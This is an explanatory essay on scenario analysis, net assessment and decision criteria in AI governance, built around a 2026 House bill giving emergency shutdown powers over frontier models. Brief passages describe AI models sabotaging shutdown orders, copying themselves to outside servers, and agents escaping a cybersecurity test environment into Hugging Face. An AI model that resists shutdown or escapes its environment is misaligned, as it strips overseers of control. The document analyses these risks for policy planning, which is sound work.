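# Scenario analysis and net assessment in AI governance and security

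## Planning when the odds are not agreed

Scenario analysis and net assessment are planning methods for people who must decide before they can agree on what is likely to happen. In scenario analysis, planners describe several different futures and ask how a proposed policy would fare in each. In net assessment, analysts compare rivals over years or decades, looking at trends, lasting strengths and weaknesses, and how each side tends to behave. Both methods grew out of American defence planning in the Cold War. Researchers and governments now apply them to artificial intelligence, where they must make many decisions before the odds are settled.

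Whether a government should hold emergency powers over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) is one of those decisions. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to customers earns at least $500 million a year from doing so. Such companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model and cut off its users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, and sabotage of an instruction to shut the model down. A company would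 have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime.

The case for legislating early rests on an episode from the month before. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive because officials thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak, and the models went offline. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complains that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that let it choose only between doing nothing and causing a shutdown with worldwide effects. The directive's legal basis was also doubtful, since an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, points out that nobody has settled whether export rules apply to a foreigner who uses a model hosted on American servers.

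Critics of this approach object that emergency powers can outlast emergencies. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* cites a 1945 Michigan law that let a governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely, until the state's Supreme Court struck it down during the COVID-19 pandemic. The institute, a libertarian think tank, wants objective triggers and firm limits on scope and duration. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a planned action or a review of the plan. Both camps want the rules written before an emergency, but they disagree about whether a runaway model or an official with unchecked power is the greater danger. California faces the same choice. An expert panel proposed a state shutdown power in November, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt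 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

If everyone agreed on the odds, simple arithmetic would settle whether to have the power to order a shutdown. Let *p* be the chance, in any one year, of an emergency that calls for a shutdown, *L* the loss that a lawful shutdown would avert, and *C* the yearly cost of having the power, including compliance, mistaken orders and abuse. The power is worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. With invented figures of $1 billion for *C* and $200 billion for *L*, the break-even chance is 1 in 200 a year. Insurers and dam engineers reason this way from long records of fires and floods. Economists call it decision under risk, following Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

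Disagreement among experts about *p* affects the result only if their estimates fall on both sides of 1 in 200. It is a problem when, for example, one respected group estimates 1 in 20, another estimates 1 in 5,000, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

That is one form of deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines the term as a situation in which experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the possible events are, or how to value the outcomes. All three problems apply to the shutdown power. If a model has already copied itself to servers outside its developer's control, an order to the developer averts very little and *L* falls close to zero, so people who disagree about how models escape will disagree about *L*. *C* includes abuse of the power,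 which a civil libertarian and a security official will weigh very differently even if they accept the same facts.

Bayesian decision theorists object that people rely on probabilities even when they call them unknown. A member of Congress who votes against the power acts as though *p* were below break-even, and might as well state an estimate. This objection is hard to answer for one person deciding alone. But a legislature has hundreds of members who don't share an estimate of *p*, and a law has to last through changes of majority. This explains the interest in versions of the power that people with different estimates could all accept. Planners can still add probabilities afterwards by giving some futures more weight than others.

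### Why AI resists agreed odds

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have not yet been able to check their predictions against outcomes, as weather forecasters can within a day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, counts this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters also like to start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, but the research group Convergence Analysis observes that many questions about catastrophe from AI have no similar past cases. Debate has not produced agreement either. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions, had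 months to argue and an incentive to persuade one another, but the two groups finished still far apart on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Forecasts on nearer-term questions about AI can be checked against outcomes, and their record is mediocre but not hopeless. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis cites a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Sarma and colleagues also find that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value. There is no such record for AGI or catastrophe, the events for which a government would want an emergency power.

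Forecasts of AGI also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A legislator might take the two phrases for synonyms, despite the 69-year gap. Even under a single definition, framing the question differently can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years. The drafters of the House bill partly avoided this problem by tying their trigger to deaths and dollar amounts. But their list of covered incidents also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and officials may find it much harder to agree on whether one has occurred.

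Unlike floods, AI companies and foreign governments change their behavior in response to policy. The House bill covers companies that offer their models to outsiders, so a laboratory that kept its models for its own use would fall outside it. A rival government might treat an American shutdown power as a reason to slow down or as a chance to catch up. Analysts therefore cannot establish *p* first and then use it to choose a policy, because *p* depends partly on which policy is chosen.

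In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe how a planning system that requires likelihoods can leave out such dangers. British officials rank national risks by likelihood and impact, and their assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. The paper also cites pandemic influenza, which headed the British register from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for it did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they could COVID-19. Since officials had ranked a pandemic first, the example counts at least as much against planning around a single version of a danger as against ranking dangers by likelihood.

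### Forecast, scenario, net assessment, exercise

A *forecast* states how likely something is, or when it will happen, in a way that someone can score later. For the shutdown power, a useful forecast would give the probability that, before the end of 2028, a frontier model does at least $100 million of damage that its developer did not intend. That probability bears on how quickly Congress should act. A rival bill, the Frontier Act, depends more on forecasting. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Somebody would have to judge the catastrophe imminent before it happened, whereas the Kill Switch Act allows the emergency order only after an incident.

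A *scenario* is a detailed description of one possible future, which planners write to prepare for that future whether or not they expect it. In a short scenario from Mengesha and colleagues, an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's systems to rented cloud servers. Planners can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need without estimating how likely the escape is. The scenario also reveals a gap in the House bill. The escape would probably count as a covered incident, because the definition includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the Secretary's order goes to the covered company whose model it is. The emergency section gives the Secretary no power over the cloud company running the copy, unless that company also meets the bill's thresholds.

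A second case has already happened. Lieu opens his argument with OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His bill excludes anything that occurs within "red-teaming or other structured testing", but it is unclear whether that covers agents that have left the test environment. A company's lawyers would probably contest the point within the 48 hours.

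A *net assessment* is a long-range comparison of rivals. The analyst weighs trends, both sides' behaviour, and asymmetries, which are lasting differences in resources, geography, doctrine or organisation that one side could exploit. This diagnosis comes before anyone proposes a policy. A net assessment of the shutdown power might compare the United States and China over ten years. It could cover which country's hospitals, banks and armed forces rely more on a few hosted models, which government can already stop a model with a telephone call, and how customers abroad would react if they learned that Washington could switch off a service they pay for. The analyst might conclude that the power corrects an American weakness, or that it gives Chinese companies a selling point. Even an accurate forecast of the next incident would not reveal this.

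An *exercise* is a structured game, such as a wargame or tabletop exercise, in which people play decision-makers in a scenario. The organisers would assign players the roles of the Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and a company's chief executive, start a clock, and give them ambiguous reports. The bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials before issuing an order. Players would find out whether that takes an hour or a weekend, and whether anyone will sign an order that could also shut down hospital systems.

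### Where the methods came from

In the 1950s RAND worked mainly for the US Air Force, and Herman Kahn, a physicist on its staff, wanted officers to think through nuclear war in detail. No one had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so there was no record to estimate the odds from. Kahn instead wrote out sequences of events, describing how a crisis might begin, what each side might do next, and what would survive. He called them scenarios, a word from the film business. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) introduced the practice to a wide and often appalled public.

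Around 1970 Pierre Wack, a French planner at Royal Dutch Shell, adapted Kahn's practice to business. Wack's group gave Shell's managers several accounts of how the oil market could develop instead of a single forecast. He cared less about which account came true than about whether the managers changed how they understood the business.

Net assessment also traces back to RAND, but by a separate route. Andrew Marshall, an economist and a colleague of Kahn's there, became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973 and stayed until 2015. According to CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a think tank's appeal against the office's closure that year, Marshall's staff were originally asked to tell the Secretary of Defense where the United States stood in its military competition with the Soviet Union, which way the trends ran, where the American advantages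 and disadvantages lay, and where problems and opportunities might arise.

Computers later expanded scenario analysis. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that analysts look for near-term strategies that work reasonably well across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Planners call a policy robust if it does acceptably well across many scenarios, even if it is not the best policy in any of them.

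### Five jobs, and the evidence for each

People who commission this kind of work want at least five different things from it, often from the same document, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Job | What it would mean for the shutdown power | Evidence that a method does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Widen attention | Officials notice a danger they had left off the list, such as a model on rented servers | People who used the method consider possibilities that similar people without it miss |
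| Test policies | Drafters find the futures in which the power fails, and mend it | The mended policy holds up in situations the testers did not pick, and does better than policies from ordinary drafting |
| Compare rivals | Analysts judge whether the power helps or hurts the United States against China | Archives or later data confirm what the rival had, wanted and did |
| Rehearse crises | Officials practise issuing and obeying an order | Teams that rehearsed do better in a later emergency, or in a fresh exercise, than teams that did not |
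| Estimate likelihood | Forecasters put a number on a covered incident by a given date | Good scores over many resolved forecasts |

Success at one of these jobs is poor evidence about the others. Suppose a scenario writer had described agents breaking out of a test a year before OpenAI's agents did. The writer would deserve some credit as a forecaster, but how much would depend on how many of their other scenarios never happened. The correct prediction also wouldn't show whether officials who read the scenario wrote better law. Similarly, if half the teams in an exercise refuse to order a shutdown, we can't infer that real Secretaries would refuse half the time, because the players are few, they know it is a game, and the organisers chose the crisis.

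The same document can also serve different purposes, depending on how readers use it. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, as grounds for preparation, and to spend less time debating the exact probability. When planners use a forecast this way, it serves the purposes in the first two rows of the table, and a good Brier score would no longer be enough to justify it.

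## How scenarios are built

Scenario planners have to choose a few futures from an unlimited number. Four methods for choosing them differ mainly in their starting point: two large uncertainties, a longer list of factors, the present day, or a desired outcome.

### Two axes, four stories

In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) describe "intuitive logics" as the standard scenario method. It grew out of Kahn's and Wack's work. Planners rely on judgement more than on a formal model, and write a few contrasting futures that all seem plausible. The best-known procedure for building these futures uses two axes.

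Planners begin by listing driving forces, the outside developments that could change how their decision turns out. They rank each force by how much it matters to the decision and by how uncertain it is. If a force matters greatly but its direction is almost certain, they include it in every scenario. If it is uncertain but hardly matters, they drop it. They choose two of the forces that rank high on both counts, give each two opposite outcomes, and cross them to make a grid. They then write a story for each of the four corners, describing how the world got there.

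For the shutdown power in the House bill, planners might choose two uncertainties, who holds the most dangerous models and how clear an incident is. If a few companies hold the models on their own servers and a failure is plain to everyone, an emergency order works as the drafters intend. If those companies hold the models but people dispute the failure, the Secretary may hesitate to issue an order. If anybody can download the models and the failure is plain, officials agree on the danger but no company can stop it. If anybody can download the models and people dispute the failure, officials can't agree on the danger or do much about it.

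Much of the method's appeal is that people can easily remember and discuss four such stories, but the writers have to fix or improvise everything outside the two axes. The two forces also need to vary independently. If planners cross the electricity available to data centres with the amount of computing the centres do, one of the four scenarios is impossible, because it has data centres running at full capacity without power.

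A grid can have more than four cells. Convergence Analysis gives a three-by-three example. One axis is when AGI arrives (in about five years, in about twenty, or "business as usual"), and the other is how hard alignment is (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Planners can use the grid to see how the two factors interact, which they would miss by varying one at a time. If alignment is easy, early AGI might bring its benefits sooner at little extra danger, so five years could be preferable to twenty, even though twenty would probably look better on timing alone.

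The ranking step depends on the list of forces, and people tend to list what they already worry about. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, MIT Sloan Management Review, December 2025) suggests starting instead from the "ghost scenario", the future that managers take for granted in their present strategy. Planners find it by interviewing managers or reading board minutes, and then write scenarios that contradict its most important assumptions. The ghost scenario behind the House bill would include a model that sits on its developer's servers and a developer who obeys.

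### Morphological analysis

Planners who want to consider more than two uncertainties can use morphological analysis. They list the factors that matter, give each a few possible values, and treat every combination of values as a candidate future. Then they discard combinations containing any pair of values that cannot occur together, and choose a varied set from the rest.

Suppose planners describe a runaway model by four factors, each with three possible values. The model may run on its developer's servers, on a rented cloud or on thousands of private computers. Stopping it may take one command from the developer or joint action by several companies, or nobody may know how to stop it. The developer, a customer or a foreign government may notice it first. By then it may have done no damage, some or a great deal. Together, the factors give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

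No single command can stop a model on thousands of private computers, so the planners rule out every combination that pairs a model spread that widely with shutdown by a single command. Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations. The excluded pair fixes two factors, which removes the 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of the other two and leaves 72. Excluding a pair of values from the other two factors removes only eight more, because one of the nine combinations containing it is already gone. To get a wide spread of scenarios, planners look for combinations that differ on as many factors as possible. From the original 81, they can pick nine such that any two differ on at least three of the four factors.

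Checking pairs instead of whole combinations saves a lot of work when there are many factors. It saves little in the four-factor example, which has 54 pairs and 81 combinations. But Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors with 47 values in total, which give 15,116,544 combinations but only about a thousand pairs. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. As Convergence Analysis notes, such scenarios predict events only as well as the experts do. Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations in their study of European competition law, but they mostly judged the law against one factor at a time, which loses the main benefit of combining factors.

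### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI: Possible futures* (July 2025), a set of scenarios for policymakers. Its team began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI. They wanted factors that were as independent of one another as possible, so they set aside those they regarded as mainly causes of the others ("upstream") or mainly effects ("downstream"). Nine yes-or-no questions remained:

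- Can AI agents reliably do ordinary office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align systems too capable for people to check?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is any developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can the public download the weights of a very large model?
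- Have Washington and Beijing both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed a binding limit on AI development?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The centre lists four combinations that it struck out. One was a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China and no treaty, since a developer a year ahead of everyone hardly fits with a close race. Another was an all-out race between the two governments without automated AI research. The team thought that governments would probably not escalate until AI was speeding up its own development. They also struck out unsolved alignment in worlds without automated research, where they thought it mattered less, and powerful open models that cause no large-scale misuse. (The centre's notation for this last case marks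 the opposite pairing, open models with failed guardrails, but its explanation is clear.)

Only the exclusion of the front-runner rules out something close to a contradiction in terms. The exclusion about the race rests on a forecast of how politicians will behave, and they could well race for a capability they merely expect. The centre calls harmless open models plausible, but left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. An official who uses these scenarios to test a ban on open models should therefore know that they omit the futures in which the ban would be least needed.

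Those four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. (Research, alignment and rivalry together have five permitted settings, lead, front-runner and treaty have seven, open models and guardrails have three, and agents have two, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.) The team then grouped these into about ten stories, so most of the reduction came from its judgment about which differences mattered. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, helped revise the drafts. For example, the arms-race story at first led only to open conflict. After hearing from the experts, the team added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

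The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* considers nine factors, but its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control development. The result is close to a two-axis grid.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls for lack of good data, and AI settles into narrow uses | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
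| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable agents and tighten their hold on the market | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | A state-backed training run produces a leap in automated research | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI automates its own research and superintelligence follows | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

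The factors that the team set aside include a public backlash, mass job losses, a global economic crisis, a Chinese move against Taiwan, and the quality of security at AI companies. Several return as events within the stories, such as the invasion of Taiwan that disrupts chip supplies in Hot war. But since Taiwan is not one of the nine factors, the method did not prompt the team to ask what a blockade would do in a Plateau world. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting models from theft has a similar problem, because security is the factor it most needs to vary. Requiring factors to be independent is a sensible way to limit the number of combinations, but it excludes some factors that a government can change directly.

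### Forwards from today, backwards from an ending

Writers can also skip the grid and describe a single future in chronological order. They start from the present, ask what each company and government would probably do next, record the result with dates and numbers, and repeat from there. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) works this way, and *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with others, takes much the same form. Dating every event reveals timing problems that a grid doesn't show, such as an agency that needs two days to respond to something that takes an hour.

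A single path is very unlikely to come true as written. Ten steps that each have an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before them, have a joint chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, even though detail tends to make a story feel likelier. One remedy is to let the timeline branch. Both endings of "Plateau" share an opening up to early 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. The endings differ in how that run turns out, so planners who read both know to watch for its result. In "A bright winter", the run disappoints and investment collapses. In "Decentralised mayhem", it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open model, and a group of researchers breaks the safeguards.

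In backcasting, planners describe a future end state in some detail, then work backward, asking what would have to be true just before each stage, until they reach something that someone could do now. This shows what a goal requires and which preparations have to start early. It can also reveal that a necessary step is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to reach the goal.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reason in much this way. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe. The end state they want is a worldwide halt to frontier AI, perhaps lasting decades. To enforce it, governments would have to check what the world's AI chips were doing. Before that they would have to find the chips, and earlier still, agree that the danger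 justified the effort. Barnett and Scher therefore ask governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping, before anyone has decided to use it. The House bill would supply a small domestic part of that switch.

### The world and one's own strategy

Plateau is an environment scenario, which describes conditions the planner has to live with. The halt is a strategy scenario, which describes a course of action and its results. The same events can be either, depending on who is planning. An American state project to build superintelligence, for example, is a strategy for Washington but part of the environment for Brussels. Barnett and Scher set out four strategy scenarios and discuss what each would need to work.

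In *Off Switch and Halt*, governments build the means to stop dangerous AI work and later use them jointly. They would need a shared view of the risk, reliable monitoring of chips, and an agreement that survives elections. A pause by the United States alone would gain time only if American companies were well ahead; otherwise, China would have to stop too. The halt could also fail if better algorithms made dangerous training possible on ordinary computers.

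In the *US National Project*, Washington takes control of domestic development and races to build AI far more capable than human experts, hoping to control AI development everywhere else. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail, which imply seven conditions for success. The United States must keep its lead, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and avoid a war. AI must keep improving and stay aligned. The lead must then become a decisive advantage over other countries, and the government must be able to use that advantage without anyone seizing power through it.

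In *Light-Touch*, companies are in charge and governments intervene little, much as in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher were writing. For this scenario to end well, alignment would have to be fairly easy, and defensive technology would have to protect against terrorists who are not deterred by threats of retaliation. Barnett and Scher doubt both, and they expect governments to step in anyway once AI matters enough to national security.

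In *Threat of Sabotage*, rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's projects. For this to work, each state would need clear red lines, believable threats, and the ability to detect a forbidden project and disable it before it succeeded. Security at the laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments observe and interfere. Even then, the rivals could build a misaligned system for ordinary commercial reasons.

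Barnett and Scher also rate the risks of each strategy. By lock-in they mean a lasting bad outcome such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

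These are the judgements of two people who openly favour a halt, and the comparison is not quite even. The halt's low ratings seem to describe a halt that countries have agreed and enforced, whereas the National Project's high ratings include the ways it could go wrong. A treaty that half the world ignored would need its own row. A fairer comparison would turn the conditions into environment factors, such as whether alignment is easy and whether states can detect hidden projects, and test all four strategies under the same settings. The Centre for Future Generations also mixes choices with environment factors. One of its nine factors is a treaty that the EU would have to sign, which is partly a choice for a European official.

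### Whether to attach probabilities

Ramirez and colleagues hold that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", because under deep uncertainty nobody can judge the odds. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, so that readers would think about each future on its own terms. The best argument against giving likelihoods is that a minister who reads that Plateau has a 50 per cent chance and Hot war 3 per cent will plan for Plateau, even if the policy in front of her would fail worst in Hot war. Assigning probabilities is also technically difficult, because a set of stories doesn't cover every possible future, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent, and any one detailed story has a tiny probability.

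Convergence Analysis, by contrast, argues that scenarios need probabilities. A strategy that worked in every scenario would not need them, but most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone has to decide which group is likelier. Suppose a strict licensing law does 10 units better than a mild one in Take-off and 2 units worse in Plateau. If those were the only two futures, the strict law would do better on average whenever Take-off had more than one chance in six. As with the break-even chance for the shutdown power, legislators would only have to judge whether the probability is above or below that figure.

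Planners who don't assign probabilities to scenarios still judge how likely they are. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations it found implausible, and it excluded a race without automated research because of what governments would "likely" do. Readers can examine that judgement only because the centre published it. Numerical probabilities do the most harm while people are still writing and absorbing the scenarios, when the purpose is to consider more possibilities. But when the better of two policies depends on the scenario, it is hard to choose between them without some idea of the odds. Estimates are easier to make, and to check later, for a broad condition, such as whether AI automates its own research by 2030, than for a whole story with characters and dates.

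### Using language models

Building scenarios the traditional way can take six months or more. Ramirez and colleagues describe two companies, the Finnish food producer Fazer and the British employee benefits provider Unum Limited, that finished in about two months with help from language models. Staff used the models to help with research before the workshops and to turn the results into narratives and short videos afterwards.

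Unum's staff and outside specialists built its scenarios, and a language model then wrote the narratives. The ghost scenario assumed that present trends would continue and that AI would moderately disrupt employment. Unum's strategy team prepared cards stating opposite outcomes, such as AI creating skilled jobs or displacing workers on a large scale. Groups of staff and specialists then mapped chains of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. The team merged similar maps and ended up with the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed in AI's effect on the demand for workers and in how far the government would intervene.

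Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models cut the time needed for the narratives and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum. They don't explain how they got those figures, and two of the four authors work for the companies. The estimates also cover only the final products. Both companies also saved effort by concentrating on a few assumptions (Fazer started from 15, and Unum tested two), so the software alone doesn't explain the short schedules.

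Both companies checked what the models produced. Unum's team read the original sources that a model had found, and Fazer had outside experts review the scenario descriptions and the data behind them. Fazer's staff also asked a model for a second opinion on each scenario, including reasons it might not be plausible. That seems a better use of a model than another of their prompts, which asked it to make a description "more captivating". Captivating writing may hold an executive's attention, but it doesn't make a scenario more plausible.

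Independent evidence is scarce. Chermack and colleagues, who introduced a 2026 special issue of California Management Review on scenario planning, report that several AI-related papers did not pass its editorial and review process.

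## How policies are compared across scenarios

Planners can compare policies by making a table with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario, then rating how well each policy would do in each scenario. One policy rarely does best in every scenario, so they also need a criterion for choosing among them. Decision theorists have proposed several criteria, which can favor different policies even when everyone agrees on the ratings.

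### Four decision criteria

A fictional government has to choose between three policies for frontier AI: strict rules now, waiting, or monitoring with triggers (light rules that tighten if certain warning signs appear). Each policy gets an invented score, where higher is better, for slow, steady and rapid AI progress. Waiting scores very well if progress is slow, because it avoids the burden of unnecessary rules, but very badly if progress is rapid.

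In the formulas below, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of policy *a* in scenario *s*, and *P*(*s*) is the probability of that scenario.

- *Expected value*: choose the policy with the highest Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), its average payoff weighted by probability.
- *Maximin*: choose the policy with the highest min *u*(*a*, *s*), its payoff in its own worst scenario.
- *Minimax regret*: for each scenario, work out the regret *R*(*a*, *s*) = max *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*), where *b* runs through all the policies on offer. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
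- *Satisficing*: set a threshold *t* and accept any policy for which *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t* in every scenario, or in enough of them.

The expected values in the table use probabilities of 0.6 for slow progress, 0.3 for steady and 0.1 for rapid.

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
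| Wait | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 | 6 |
| Monitor with triggers | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7.2 | 3 | 3 |

Waiting has the highest expected value. Under maximin, the government would choose strict rules, whose lowest payoff is 4. A payoff's regret is how far it falls below the best payoff in its column, which is 10, 7 or 6. Monitoring has regrets of 2, 0 and 3. Each of the other policies has a regret of 6 in at least one column, so minimax regret favours monitoring.

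The result of satisficing depends heavily on the threshold. If the government requires at least 3 points in every scenario, strict rules and monitoring both pass. If it requires 4, only strict rules pass, and if it requires 5, no policy does. If it instead wants at least 7 points in as many scenarios as possible, monitoring meets that threshold in two scenarios, waiting in one and strict rules in none.

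Maximin needs no probabilities, but this means the government would choose strict rules even if rapid progress had a one-in-a-million chance. Regret is less one-sided because it also counts what a cautious policy gives up if the danger never comes. Lempert and colleagues favour it partly because people later judge a decision against what was possible at the time. They sometimes divide the regret by the best payoff in that scenario, because a shortfall of $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

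None of the four criteria settles a dispute about the payoffs. A civil libertarian might give strict rules 1 point instead of 4 under slow progress, and maximin would then favour monitoring.

### How much agreement a choice requires

People who disagree about probabilities can sometimes still agree on a policy. Suppose everyone accepts that slow progress is twice as likely as steady progress but nobody agrees on *p*, the probability of rapid progress. The expected values are then:

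- Wait: 8.67 × (1 − *p*)
- Monitor: 7.67 × (1 − *p*) + 3*p*
- Strict rules: 4.33 × (1 − *p*) + 6*p*

Waiting is best if *p* is below 0.25, monitoring is best if *p* is between 0.25 and about 0.53, and strict rules are best above that. Legislators who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.5 can therefore vote for the same monitoring bill, because they only need to agree that *p* is in the middle range.

Legislators whose estimates of *p* fall outside the interval can also calculate how much they would lose by compromising. One who thinks *p* is 0.05 expects to lose 0.8 points by accepting monitoring instead of waiting, and 3.8 by accepting strict rules. A colleague who thinks *p* is 0.7 expects to lose 1.1 points by accepting monitoring instead of strict rules, and 2.9 by waiting. Both would lose much less under monitoring than under the other side's preferred policy.

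The interval also depends on the odds of slow against steady progress. If steady progress is twice as likely as slow, monitoring is at least as good as waiting however small *p* is, and strict rules become better than monitoring when *p* exceeds about 0.47. If the odds are anywhere between 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, monitoring is best when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.47. An analyst can report that narrower range without settling on exact odds.

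### How an added option can change the choice

Under minimax regret, adding a policy can change how the existing ones rank, a fault that could matter in politics. Suppose a lobby adds a fourth policy, an all-out emergency programme with a payoff of 0 under slow progress, 0 under steady progress and 12 under rapid progress. The best available payoff under rapid progress rises from 6 to 12, so every other policy's regret in that scenario rises by 6.

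| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if steady | Regret if rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Monitor with triggers | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Emergency programme | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

The government switches from monitoring to strict rules because strict rules now have the smallest maximum regret. It switches even though it has learned nothing new about either policy and doesn't adopt the emergency programme. Lobbyists who want strict rules could therefore get them by proposing a more extreme policy that they don't expect anyone to accept.

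Expected value doesn't have this fault. Adding the emergency programme would change the choice only if *p* were above 0.46, where the programme itself has the highest expected value. Satisficing on payoffs also avoids the problem, since whether a policy reaches the threshold doesn't depend on which other policies are available. Satisficing on regret does have the fault. Monitoring's regret was 3 or less in every scenario before the emergency programme was added, but now exceeds 3 in at least one.

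Minimax regret has other weaknesses when groups use it to make decisions. Lempert and colleagues, following the statistician L. J. Savage, note that participants can manipulate the result by misstating how much weight they give to different futures, and that a very unlikely disaster can dominate the choice.

### Robust decision making

Comparing policies across only three scenarios leaves out most of what could happen. Robust decision making, a method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses hundreds to millions of simulated futures instead. The analysts and the parties to the decision start by listing the uncertainties they can't control, the policies they could adopt, and the measures each party would use to judge the results. They also need a computer model that can calculate how a given policy would perform on those measures under given conditions.

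Lempert and colleagues run each policy through every future. A search program then looks for combinations of conditions in which a policy misses its targets, and the parties revise the policy and run it again. Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and under the different parties' measures of success.

Another small, invented model shows how the search works. Suppose an AI model escapes onto rented servers, and a government order to shut it down works only if it comes before copies have spread too widely to find. Officials may take 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours to notice the escape, and consultation and paperwork then take another 10 hours. The copies may spread too widely to find in 12, 24, 48 or 96 hours. These possibilities combine into 16 futures, and the order arrives in time in nine of them.

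The analysts want a short description of the seven failures. "Copies spread within 24 hours" fits six of them, but it also fits two successes. If the analysts add "and officials take at least 24 hours to notice", the description no longer fits any successes, but it fits only four of the failures. The share of failures that a description fits is called its *coverage*, and the share of the futures it fits that are failures is called its *density*. Increasing one usually reduces the other.

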